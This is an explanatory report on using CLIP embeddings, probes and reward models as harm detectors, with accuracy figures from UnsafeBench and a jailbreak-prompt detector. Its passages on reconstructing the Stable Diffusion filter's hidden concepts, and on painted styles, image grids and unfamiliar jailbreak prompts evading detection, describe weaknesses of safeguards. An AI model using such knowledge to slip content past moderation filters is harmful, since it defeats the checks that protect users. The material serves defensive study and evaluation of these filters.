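# Contrastive image-text models and reward models as off-the-shelf harm detectors

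## What are these models, and why are they used to detect harm?

A contrastive image-text model is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A reward model is a neural network that scores how much people would like an answer to a prompt, and AI developers use these models to train chatbots. Neither kind was built to detect harmful content, but both reduce an input to a single number, and many versions are free to download. Researchers and engineers have therefore started setting a threshold for that number and treating anything on the wrong side of it as pornography, violence or a dangerous answer.

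### Embeddings and CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the item, so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the same point. For embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

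where $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|u\|$ is the length of the arrow.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a photograph of a dog on a beach had the embedding (3, 4). If the caption "a dog by the sea" had the embedding (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results would give 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity would be 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A caption about tax forms at (4, −3) would be at a right angle to the photograph, with a similarity of 0, because 12 − 12 = 0. Doubling the first caption's embedding to (8, 6) would leave its similarity at 0.96, because only direction counts. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. ViT-L/14, the CLIP version used most often in safety filters, produces 768 per image.

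*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how the two networks learn to place images near their captions. The training data were 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. At each step the networks process a batch of N pairs and compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Four pairs give 16 similarities, of which 4 belong to real pairs and 12 to mismatches. Training pushes the 4 up and the 12 down. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $t$ is a scaling factor, the penalty for image $i$ is

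$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/t}},$$

with a matching penalty for each caption across the images.

The penalty shrinks when the right caption beats the other captions in the batch. Add 0.1 to all the similarities and the fraction stays exactly as it was. CLIP's training therefore settles which caption fits an image better, and leaves open how high a good fit ought to score. (SigLIP, a later contrastive model from Google, grades each pair separately as match or mismatch. That does fix a zero point, but it is a zero point for matching.)

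After training, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it never had labelled examples. The user writes each category name as a short caption, embeds the captions once, stores them, and assigns each image to the caption with the highest similarity. The same approach can be extended to harm detection by storing the caption "nudity" and flagging every image whose similarity to it exceeds a fixed threshold. This extension departs from CLIP's training, because the model was trained to choose among captions rather than to check one similarity against a fixed number.

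### Reward models

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for adjusting a language model towards answers that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the standard recipe. People see a prompt $x$ with two answers and pick the better one. The developer then takes a language model, puts a small extra layer on top of its internal state at the last word of the answer, and trains it to produce one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

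$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer the first. Scores of −7 and −8 give the same 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer people chose. It is about 0.31 if that answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" and that developers should test it on fresh comparisons and on its effects in use, rather than rely on its raw score.

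A reward model processes a prompt and answer together and produces a score directly, whereas an embedding similarity model measures the answer against a stored picture or phrase of "harm". Reward models can be large. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built its reward model from a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated the score as a stand-in for the "quality" of a response. This report discusses the two kinds of model together because each supplies a ready-made number that came out of training for something else.

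The two kinds of model overlap. Image-preference scorers such as PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are reward models for generated images, trained on people's choices between pictures. PickScore and HPS are also CLIP models, further trained on those choices. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du et al., 2024), a benchmark of automatic judges for image generation, therefore groups these scorers with plain CLIP as "score models", which return only a number.

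In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to test whether further training had made a small language model safer. The model's answers scored from about −10 to +3. After reading samples, Pant counted answers below −3 as harmful and answers above −2 as helpful. Pant chose the reward model over GPT-4 because using GPT-4 as a judge would have meant rate limits, judgments that vary from run to run and dependence on a company's interface. Pant also considered ordinary toxicity classifiers brittle and narrow. There was some basis for using the reward model to detect harm, since its training included comparisons about harmlessness. However, the cut-offs don't allow an answer to be both harmful and helpful, as competent instructions for a crime would be. Pant applied them to separate sets of prompts, which hides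 this problem but does not solve it.

### Four families of detector

Research on harm detection compares these off-the-shelf models' scores with several alternatives. The methods differ mostly in who defined harm and when.

A *similarity detector* flags an item when its embedding is close enough to stored embeddings of harmful concepts or examples, without a classifier trained on top. The standard case is the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The design is still in use. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) describes a method that compares unfinished images during generation with stored embeddings of prohibited concepts, typically from a model such as CLIP. The method intervenes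 when the cosine similarity to any of them passes a threshold, 0.19 by default. A cosine of 0.19 would be a poor match in the toy example above, because absolute cosine values are hard to compare across models.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes embeddings from an unchanged model as input and is trained on labelled examples. One example is NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of a toolkit for cleaning image collections. It takes CLIP's 768-number embedding of an image and returns a value between 0 and 1, with a default cut-off of 0.5. The download is about 20 megabytes.

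With a *purpose-trained classifier*, the labelled safe and unsafe content has changed the model's own weights. NudeNet, an image classifier for nudity, belongs here, and so do Llama Guard and LlavaGuard, which are language and vision-language models retrained as moderators. (A vision-language model takes in pictures as well as text and replies in text.)

Finally, a *model judge* is a general language or vision-language model prompted to decide whether content is harmful. The definition of harm is written in the prompt, where anyone can edit it. Lambert's textbook also calls these judges "generative reward models", but they write out a verdict, which doesn't require the Bradley-Terry formula.

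*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested members of all four families on the same pictures. Four of its five conventional classifiers run on CLIP embeddings, which shows how much the field relies on CLIP: the Stable Diffusion filter with no training of its own, two probes, and Q16, which is between a similarity detector and a probe. Q16 compares an image with two stored text embeddings, one for morally positive and one for morally negative content, but its developers tuned those embeddings on labelled pictures instead of writing them as words. The fifth classifier, NudeNet, does not use CLIP. The model judges were GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all long since surpassed. Their replies were sometimes so wordy that Qu and colleagues trained another language model to sort them into safe, unsafe and uncertain.

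### Why the borrowed scores are cheap

Similarity detectors and probes need one pass through an encoder, which accounts for nearly all of their computation. In *SafeLens* (2026), a system for screening video, embedding a video took 37.8 milliseconds and running the probe took 0.6. At those speeds, a million videos would take about ten and a half hours to embed and ten minutes to probe. The split is similar for text. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter for chatbot prompts, the embedding took 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifier took a little over 2.

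Embeddings can also be stored and reused. A 768-number embedding takes up about three kilobytes at four bytes per number, and a company that has already computed embeddings for search or for removing duplicates can run a new detector over its whole archive without processing the images again. Detectors built on embeddings also need less labelled data. A similarity detector needs a word or a few examples, plus some way of choosing the threshold, and a probe needs far fewer labelled items than a network trained from scratch.

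Model judges are slow mainly because they generate text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two purpose-trained guards. One reasons in text before giving a verdict, which takes about 238 tokens (word fragments) and 10 seconds. The other outputs only a label and takes 68 milliseconds. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that a separate safety check by one vision-language model took 409 times as long as a probe on internal states the model had already computed. The check still took 193 times as long when it reused part of the earlier computation.

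However, speed alone is a weaker reason to use these models than it once was. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a purpose-trained guard that takes 0.313 seconds per image, which roughly matches or beats the CLIP-based classifiers in the same test, while large general models such as GPT-4o took around 5 seconds. Timings in these papers come from different machines and inputs, so they can be compared only within each paper. *Unimodal Shortcuts* also describes low latency as "evidence of feasibility, not of reliability". On this evidence, the lasting advantages of an off-the-shelf score are that the embeddings can be reused and few labels are needed.

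### Counting errors

Reliability has standard measures. Take 1,000 invented images, 100 of them harmful, and a detector that flags everything above some threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 80/100 = 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, 90/900 = 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80/170 = 47%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) = 0.59. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed images but also flag more harmless ones. With a reward model, low scores suggest harm, so raising the threshold would have this effect instead.

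Precision and F1 also depend on how common harm is in the test set. About 40% of the images in the UnsafeBench dataset are unsafe, so the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 84% there. On a platform where one image in a hundred is harmful, precision would drop to about 7%, because the detector would flag 990 harmless images for every 80 harmful ones. An F1 score from a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the number of false alarms in use.

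### Matching, preference and harm

A score trained for image-text matching or human preference probably also measures harm to some extent. Captions on the internet often name what is in the picture, including naked bodies and weapons, so CLIP has had many chances to learn what these look like. Reward models learn from people's comparisons of chatbot answers, and people often reject the dangerous or abusive answer, particularly when the instructions tell them to.

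A detector has to apply one threshold to all images or all answers, but neither kind of training compares scores that broadly. CLIP's training compares similarities within a batch. A reward model's training compares scores between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt and subtracting 5 from every answer to another leaves each Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Offsets that large are unlikely in practice because a single network produces all the scores, but the formula doesn't rule them out. The raw score is also not a probability of harm, so calibration is a separate problem. Finally, preference mixes harmlessness with accuracy, tone and style, any of which can change the reward model's score.

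What counts as harmful also varies between people and between policies, which a single score does not show. The three researchers who labelled the UnsafeBench images agreed only moderately on what was unsafe (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label one set of images under five written policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. A stored CLIP vector gives an image the same cosine similarity under all five policies, so an operator who changes the policy has to change the vectors or the threshold by hand.

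## How does a similarity score become a verdict of "unsafe"?

To turn a similarity score into a verdict, someone has to choose what to compare an item with and how similar it must be to count as unsafe. CLIP's training doesn't determine either choice. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion is a useful example because its code is public. Rando and colleagues examined the filter that came with version 1.4 in 2022 and worked out the part that its developers had hidden.

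### The Stable Diffusion filter, step by step

The filter runs after the generator has finished a picture and before the user sees it. It works from the picture alone, without the user's prompt:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three stored "special care" embeddings, each with its own threshold. If the picture exceeds any of the three thresholds, the next step becomes stricter.
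3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the picture and 17 other stored embeddings. Each is CLIP's text embedding of a word or short phrase for something the developers wanted to block, and each has its own threshold.
4. If the picture exceeds even one of these 17 thresholds, the user gets a black image instead.

The exact rule is in Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023), the code of the filter as the model-sharing company Hugging Face distributed it. Write $f(x)$ for the picture's embedding and $c_i$ for the embedding of concept $i$, both scaled to length 1, so that $f(x)\cdot c_i$ is their cosine similarity. If $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that concept, the filter blocks the picture when

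$$\max_i \big[\, f(x)\cdot c_i - \tau_i + a \,\big] > 0,$$

where $a$ is 0.01 if the picture matched a special care concept and 0 if it didn't. Adding 0.01 to every score has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

An invented filter has three concepts instead of 17, and one special care concept with a threshold of 0.21. A picture's similarity to the special care concept is 0.23, which is above the threshold, so $a$ = 0.01.

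| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score if $a$ = 0 | Score if $a$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.195 | 0.20 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.170 | 0.22 | −0.050 | −0.040 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.19 | −0.040 | −0.030 |

The score for concept A is above zero, so the filter blocks the picture. With a similarity of 0.20 to the special care concept, the same picture would have passed. A special care match is never enough by itself: a picture at 0.30 on that concept and 0.15 on A, B and C would also pass. Near misses don't add up either, because only the highest score counts. (An appendix to the paper by Rando and colleagues swaps the two values of $a$. Their main text and the code agree with the rule given here.)

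The real thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so a shift of 0.01 is a quarter of the range. They are low because CLIP similarities between pictures and text tend to be low even for decent matches. LAION, a group that publishes huge collections of captioned web images, used a smaller CLIP model to filter out badly captioned ones. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), it kept English pairs with a similarity of 0.28 or more, and cut-offs at about this level removed around 90% of the candidates.

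Drawing on experience in content moderation, Boykis (2022) writes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* that the filter still depends on human judgment, both for its thresholds and for its list of concepts. According to a comment in the code, a developer can raise $a$ to strengthen the filter, but this also blocks more harmless images.

### What the reconstruction found

The developers published the 17 concepts only as lists of numbers because, they told Rando and colleagues, they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. As a result, anyone could read the rule, but it didn't show which concepts it blocked.

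Rando and colleagues recovered the words by guessing. They ran CLIP's text encoder over common English words, swear words, body parts and the names of internet forums, and looked for results with a similarity of 1 to a stored embedding. Computing the embeddings and similarities took about a minute on one graphics card. They matched 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. A plain list in an obscure LAION repository later confirmed the result.

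All 17 concepts were sexual. The filter had no stored embedding for violence or gore, so violent test images passed. Violent images of children also passed, because the three special care concepts, which all described children, only tightened the check for sexual content. The concept list and its thresholds alone defined what counted as harmful, and Rando and colleagues found no documentation that explained either.

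The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues generated images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they put Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman in the same scene. The blocked pictures they published all crossed the threshold for "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". People attach these labels to web content, but the labels don't describe anything visible. CLIP may have learned from captions to associate such labels with Trump's face, though nobody has traced this. Fifteen attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a threshold on similarity to a word also picks up whatever else CLIP associates with that word.

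Users had little chance of diagnosing such mistakes. Boykis got a black image and an unexplained warning about potential NSFW content while trying to make an illustration with dolphins. The code identifies which concepts triggered the block but returns only a yes or no for each image.

Sexual content could also get past the filter because one embedding summarises the whole scene, and a small explicit part may not move that embedding close enough to a stored concept. Rando and colleagues suggest checking segments of the picture separately, or training CLIP further to give explicit content more weight. Qu and colleagues later noticed that the filter and two other detectors often misjudged AI-generated grids of four or nine small pictures. The same explanation fits these errors, but one of the three detectors, NudeNet, doesn't use CLIP, so CLIP's embedding can't account for all of them.

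### Q16: two learned prompts

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) presents Q16, a tool to help people document image collections. Q16 has neither a list of concepts nor a fixed similarity threshold. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for dataset creators, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety.

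They started with two short sentences, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative, and put each through CLIP's text encoder once. They then adjusted the two resulting embeddings directly, in small steps, so that labelled pictures came out closer to the correct one. CLIP itself stayed unchanged. The adjusted embeddings need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. If $s_-$ and $s_+$ are a picture's cosine similarities to the negative and the positive embedding, Q16 computes

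$$P(\text{negative} \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_-}}{e^{s_-} + e^{s_+}},$$

which is above one half exactly when $s_-$ is larger than $s_+$.

Q16 therefore classifies a picture with similarities of 0.21 and 0.19 as inappropriate, and would still do so if both values rose by 0.05. In the Stable Diffusion filter, a rise of 0.05 in every similarity would be larger than the gap between the strictest and most lenient thresholds, and would push many harmless pictures above a threshold. Q16's method is closer to CLIP's training task of choosing among captions.

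Embeddings of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere. A cosine threshold marks out a round cap on that surface, centred on the stored concept, and the Stable Diffusion filter blocks any image whose embedding falls inside at least one of its 17 caps. Q16 instead cuts the sphere in half with a plane through the centre. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, $s_- - s_+$ equals $f(x)\cdot(z_- - z_+)$, where $z_-$ and $z_+$ are the learned embeddings, and this is positive on one side of the plane and negative on the other. Every picture falls on one side or the other, including pictures of things absent from the labelled data.

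Those labels came from a psychology paper, *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018), which put together 2,941 photographs for experiments on moral judgment. It collected 820,525 ratings from 2,716 people on eight scales, including moral wrongness and emotional tone, or about 35 ratings per photograph on each scale. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 photographs with a mean moral rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 above 3.5 as counterexamples, and left out the 1,267 in between. Labels for 60 photographs were enough to bring accuracy on this dataset above 90%.

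With Q16, then, "harmful" means whatever these raters on average considered morally bad. The raters were in the United States and at the University of Melbourne. The people who gathered most of the photographs were mainly from the United States, with about 10% from India. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that Q16 may mostly reflect the raters' moral views, and they recommend that a person review flagged pictures instead of having them deleted automatically.

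In ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, Q16 flagged 40,501 of about 1.3 million pictures. The most frequent categories were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but it also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders, which a moderator would probably not want to remove. Q16 does cover far more than a list of sexual terms. In another collection, OpenImages, it flagged a photograph of prisoners being tortured at Abu Ghraib, which human annotators had checked and labelled only with words such as "person" and "clothing".

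Researchers first used Q16 to document datasets and have since used it to grade image generators. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a generated picture as unsafe if either Q16 or the nudity classifier NudeNet flags it. Because Q16 relies on moral ratings that psychologists published in 2018, those ratings still affect how safe a new image generator is measured to be.

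### The LAION detector: a probe with labels from CLIP

LAION needed a detector for pornographic and sexualised pictures that it could run on more than five billion images. It had already computed CLIP embeddings for all of them, so it trained a small neural network as a probe on those embeddings. LAION tagged about 3% of the pictures as suspect but left them in the collection so that each user could decide what to exclude. The NVIDIA image filter mentioned earlier still uses this detector, and downloads LAION's weights the first time it runs.

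The probe learns from labeled examples which combinations of the 768 numbers count as pornographic, instead of comparing a picture with a stored concept. The quality of those labels therefore limits its accuracy. Its boundary on the sphere can bend into shapes that a cap or a flat cut can't reproduce.

*LAION-5B* describes how the team assembled about 682,000 training pictures in five classes: neutral, drawing, porn, hentai (pornographic drawings in the Japanese style) and "sexy". The team chose keywords for each class and searched an earlier LAION collection for pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the keywords. It then added pictures from an art website and from Danbooru, a collection of anime-style drawings. Most of the pictures were not labelled by hand. For a yes-or-no verdict, neutral pictures and drawings count as safe and the other three classes as unsafe.

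Most of the labels for this detector, which runs on CLIP embeddings, therefore came from CLIP similarity to a keyword, the same measure that the Stable Diffusion filter uses. Training can smooth out some noise, because a network that sees hundreds of thousands of examples need not copy every bad match, but it is much less likely to correct a systematic error. If CLIP places some kind of harmless picture near the keyword for porn, that picture enters the training set labeled as porn, and the probe learns to classify such pictures as porn. The team checked a test set by hand, with 1,000 pictures per class, which would expose such errors if they were common enough. However, the error rates printed in the paper are for an earlier classifier, built on a different network, that LAION replaced with the CLIP probe.

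Here the labelled data determine what counts as harm. The LAION team set that definition by choosing the five classes and the keywords, and by counting "sexy" as unsafe. A user of the finished detector sees only a score and a suggested cut-off.

### Matching prompts against a set of examples

A similarity detector can also store examples of harm instead of words for it. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, do this for text. Their detector screens prompts before they reach a chatbot and looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It uses a text embedding model called BGE-M3, which covers many languages and represents each prompt by 1,024 numbers. The score of a prompt $x$ is

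$$s(x) = \max_{c \in C} f(x)\cdot c,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prompt's embedding, scaled to length 1, and $C$ is the stored set of embeddings of unsafe prompts. In words, the score is the similarity to the nearest stored example. If a new prompt has similarities of 0.41, 0.70 and 0.38 to three stored ones, its score is 0.70. The detector flags it if the score reaches a threshold, which Alanova and colleagues set at 0.66 for use across languages. This figure can't be compared with Stable Diffusion's 0.19, which comes from a different embedding model.

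The formula would be identical to the Stable Diffusion filter's if that filter used the same threshold for all 17 concepts and had no special care concepts. The detector's $C$ contains examples instead of words such as "nude". A word is meant to cover a whole category, so it needs a wide cap. The detector needs thousands of examples because each covers only its own neighbourhood. Alanova and colleagues stored 13,811, all in English, and relied on the embedding model to place a Russian, Chinese or Arabic translation near its English original.

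Alanova and colleagues began with 15,237 prompts that a public dataset already labelled as unsafe, and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They then ran two purpose-trained classifiers over the rest and kept the prompts that at least one classifier confirmed as unsafe. The definition of harm therefore comes from the people who compiled the dataset and those who trained the two classifiers, and it is fixed in the example set. They chose the threshold separately, by searching for the value that caught the most unsafe prompts while flagging at most 1% of harmless ones in a validation set. This rule at least ties the threshold to a false-positive rate that an operator can understand.

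The detector is weak against unsafe prompts that resemble nothing in the set. On the most varied of the four test sets, it caught only a few percent of unsafe prompts at that false positive rate.

### Changing the definition

The four designs differ a good deal in how easily an operator can change what they flag. An operator could add violence to the Stable Diffusion filter in a few minutes, without any training, by embedding a word for it, storing the result and picking a threshold. The operator would still have to test how well the word and threshold worked.

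Q16 needs new ratings or a new cut-off for the old ones. Before searching ImageNet, Schramowski and colleagues lowered the cut-off for inappropriate photographs from a mean rating of 2.5 to 1.5, which limited the negative examples to those rated lowest, and learned the two embeddings again. The LAION probe needs new labelled pictures and another training run, but the stored embeddings of the collection can be reused.

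With prompt matching, an operator can add or delete a single example and the change takes effect at once. Each flag can also be traced to one stored prompt that a person can read and dispute, which neither Q16 nor the LAION probe allows. But the rule takes the maximum similarity, so adding an example can raise a prompt's score and never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a larger set of examples catches more unsafe prompts and also flags more harmless ones. Alanova and colleagues measured this on English prompts, at a setting far looser than their 1% target. Going from a quarter of the stored prompts to the full set raised recall from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 63% to 80%.

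## How accurately do similarity detectors and probes recognise harmful content?

Similarity detectors and probes recognise some harms fairly well, mainly nudity in photographs and attack prompts that follow a familiar template. Most do worse on AI-generated pictures, and accuracy drops much more on prompts from an unfamiliar source. Some published scores depend as much on the make-up of the test set as on the detector.

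### The UnsafeBench pictures

The fullest comparison for images is UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They turned 11 kinds of image prohibited by OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E into 158 search phrases. They used these to find real pictures in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones, mostly from Stable Diffusion, in the online gallery Lexica. Two of the researchers independently labelled each picture safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. They discarded 2,786 pictures that fitted neither label, such as blurry ones. Of the 10,146 that remained, about half were real and 4,048 were unsafe.

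The 6,098 harmless pictures turned up in the same searches as the harmful ones, so many of them look similar. For example, a search for gun violence can return a man at a shooting range. Detectors will probably raise more false alarms on such pictures than on ordinary holiday photographs. Some of the detectors' errors are arguable, because the labellers agreed only moderately.

Qu and colleagues tested eight detectors, each only on the categories that its documentation or training data covered. They tested the Stable Diffusion filter and NudeNet only on sexual images, and the LAION detector on sexual images and harassment. The LAION detector's F1 score on harassment was 0.449. Q16 covered nine categories, but not sexual images or spam. The other probe, MultiHeaded, adds five small classifiers to CLIP. Its developers trained these classifiers on 800 AI-generated pictures. The three model judges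 covered all the categories.

### Sexual images

Seven of the eight detectors cover sexual images, so this category, with 1,054 pictures, allows the widest comparison. The table gives F1 scores for the five most relevant detectors. The last row gives the score a program would get by flagging every picture, calculated from the label counts.

| Detector | All | Real | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
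| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LAION detector | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Flag everything | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.757 |

The Stable Diffusion filter beat NudeNet by a wide margin, even though the filter was not trained on labelled nudity and NudeNet was trained on about 160,000 pictures. A likely reason is that the filter uses CLIP, which has a much larger training set. NudeNet learned only from its own pictures, which software had labelled. MultiHeaded, which also uses CLIP, beat NudeNet with 800 training pictures.

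The last row shows why all of these numbers need to be read with caution. Because 65% of the pictures in this category are unsafe, flagging everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 65% and an F1 score level with the filter's. The filter may still be far more useful than flagging everything, if it lets most harmless pictures through while missing some unsafe ones. F1 alone can't show whether it does, and Qu and colleagues don't give the false positive and false negative rates for this category. With so many unsafe pictures, F1 also favours detectors that flag freely, so part of NudeNet's low score may come from a cautious threshold.

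Small differences between detectors mean little here. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a moderation system for child safety, reports a new test of Google's ShieldGemma 2, a purpose-trained classifier, on the 1,054 sexual images. It gives an F1 score of 76.7%, whereas ShieldGemma's developers had reported 64.2%. A different threshold, prompt or selection of test images could explain this gap, which is larger than the one between the Stable Diffusion filter and the LAION detector.

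### Hate, violence and the other categories

Qu and colleagues conclude that detectors perform best on sexual and shocking images and worst on hate, harassment and self-harm. The categories rank in nearly the same order by their share of unsafe images, as the second column shows.

| Category | Share unsafe | Flag everything | Q16 | MultiHeaded | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 16% | 0.278 | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.423 |
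| Self-harm | 19% | 0.314 | 0.483 | – | 0.590 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.366 | 0.475 | – | 0.681 |
| Deception | 35% | 0.516 | 0.652 | – | 0.673 |
| Health | 36% | 0.532 | 0.498 | – | 0.492 |
| Spam | 40% | 0.568 | – | – | 0.537 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.594 | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.738 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 0.686 | 0.571 | – | 0.780 |
| Political | 59% | 0.739 | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.780 |
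| Sexual | 65% | 0.786 | – | 0.757 | 0.847 |

Q16's F1 score on hateful images is only 0.533, partly because just 160 of the 990 images in the category are hateful. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the harmless ones, which produced more false alarms than correct detections because there were so many more harmless images. If 65% of the images had been unsafe, as in the sexual category, the same error rates would have given an F1 score of 0.78, almost exactly what the Stable Diffusion filter scored on nudity.

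GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images (14%), but it trails Q16 in the table because it flagged 43% of the harmless ones. If 65% of the images had been unsafe, it would have scored 0.82 and beaten Q16. Which detector is better on hate therefore depends on how common hateful images are and how serious it is to miss one.

In the illegal activity, politics and health categories, Q16 did worse than flagging every picture would have. For at least the last two, the definition of harm probably matters more than CLIP's ability to recognise what a picture shows. OpenAI's policy prohibited pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and medical treatment, while Q16 was trained on ratings of moral wrongness, and few people consider vaccination immoral. When Qu and colleagues trained probes on UnsafeBench's own labels, the probes reached an overall F1 score of 0.859 on held-out pictures, so CLIP's embeddings contain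 a good deal of relevant information that Q16 does not use.

More recent checks of these detectors are smaller. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three detectors with labels that two people agreed on for 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion filter matched the labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier that appears to be MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. All of the filter's stored concepts are sexual, so part of its shortfall may be due to missing coverage rather than poor recognition. *InGuard* (2026) lists the filter, Q16, NudeNet and the LAION classifier, all older detectors, among those widely deployed, and cautions that their coverage of gore needs separate testing.

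Q16 looks better at comparing image generators than at judging single images. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Q16 and GPT-4o each scored the safety of generated images on a violence task across many models and settings, and their scores had a correlation of 0.943. But these scores are totals, so two detectors can rank generators in the same order while disagreeing about many individual images.

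### Why AI-generated pictures are harder

On sexual images, the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 score fell from 0.833 on real pictures to 0.727 on generated ones, and the LAION detector's and NudeNet's scores fell too. Part of this again comes from the share of unsafe pictures, which was 69% among the real pictures and 61% among the generated ones, but that difference could explain at most about half of the filter's drop. MultiHeaded's score rose from 0.692 to 0.815. It was trained only on AI-generated pictures, which suggests that detectors do best on the kind of picture that they, or the model they are built on, learned from.

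To understand the errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified pictures by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings and looked at the most central picture in each group. Two features stood out among the generated pictures: nudity or violence in a painted style, and the grids of small pictures described earlier.

They then tried to produce the errors on purpose. They picked 40 realistic photographs, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the relevant detectors had classified correctly. They made nine variants of each, six "in the style of oil painting", using Stable Diffusion at increasing strength, and three as 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grids. After checking by hand that the painted variants still showed the same content, they kept 17 originals and their 153 variants. They tested the LAION detector and NudeNet on the sexual pictures and Q16 on the violent ones. Accuracy generally fell as the style grew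 stronger and the grids larger.

This supports the explanation, but 17 originals across two categories are too few to say how large the effect is. The selection also biases the result, because the detectors had classified every original correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The labellers applied the policy regardless of style, even to doubtful cases such as painted nudes, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether artistic versions of unsafe content are still unsafe.

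### Prompts that resemble known attacks

Studies of text screens often report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are, but it doesn't measure how well a screen performs at any particular threshold.

Alanova and colleagues tested their stored English attack prompts on four public datasets, in English and machine-translated into three other languages. They report recall at a threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless prompts.

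| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Recall, English | Recall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the stored prompts | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20–23% |
| Another set of templated attacks | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 79–88% |
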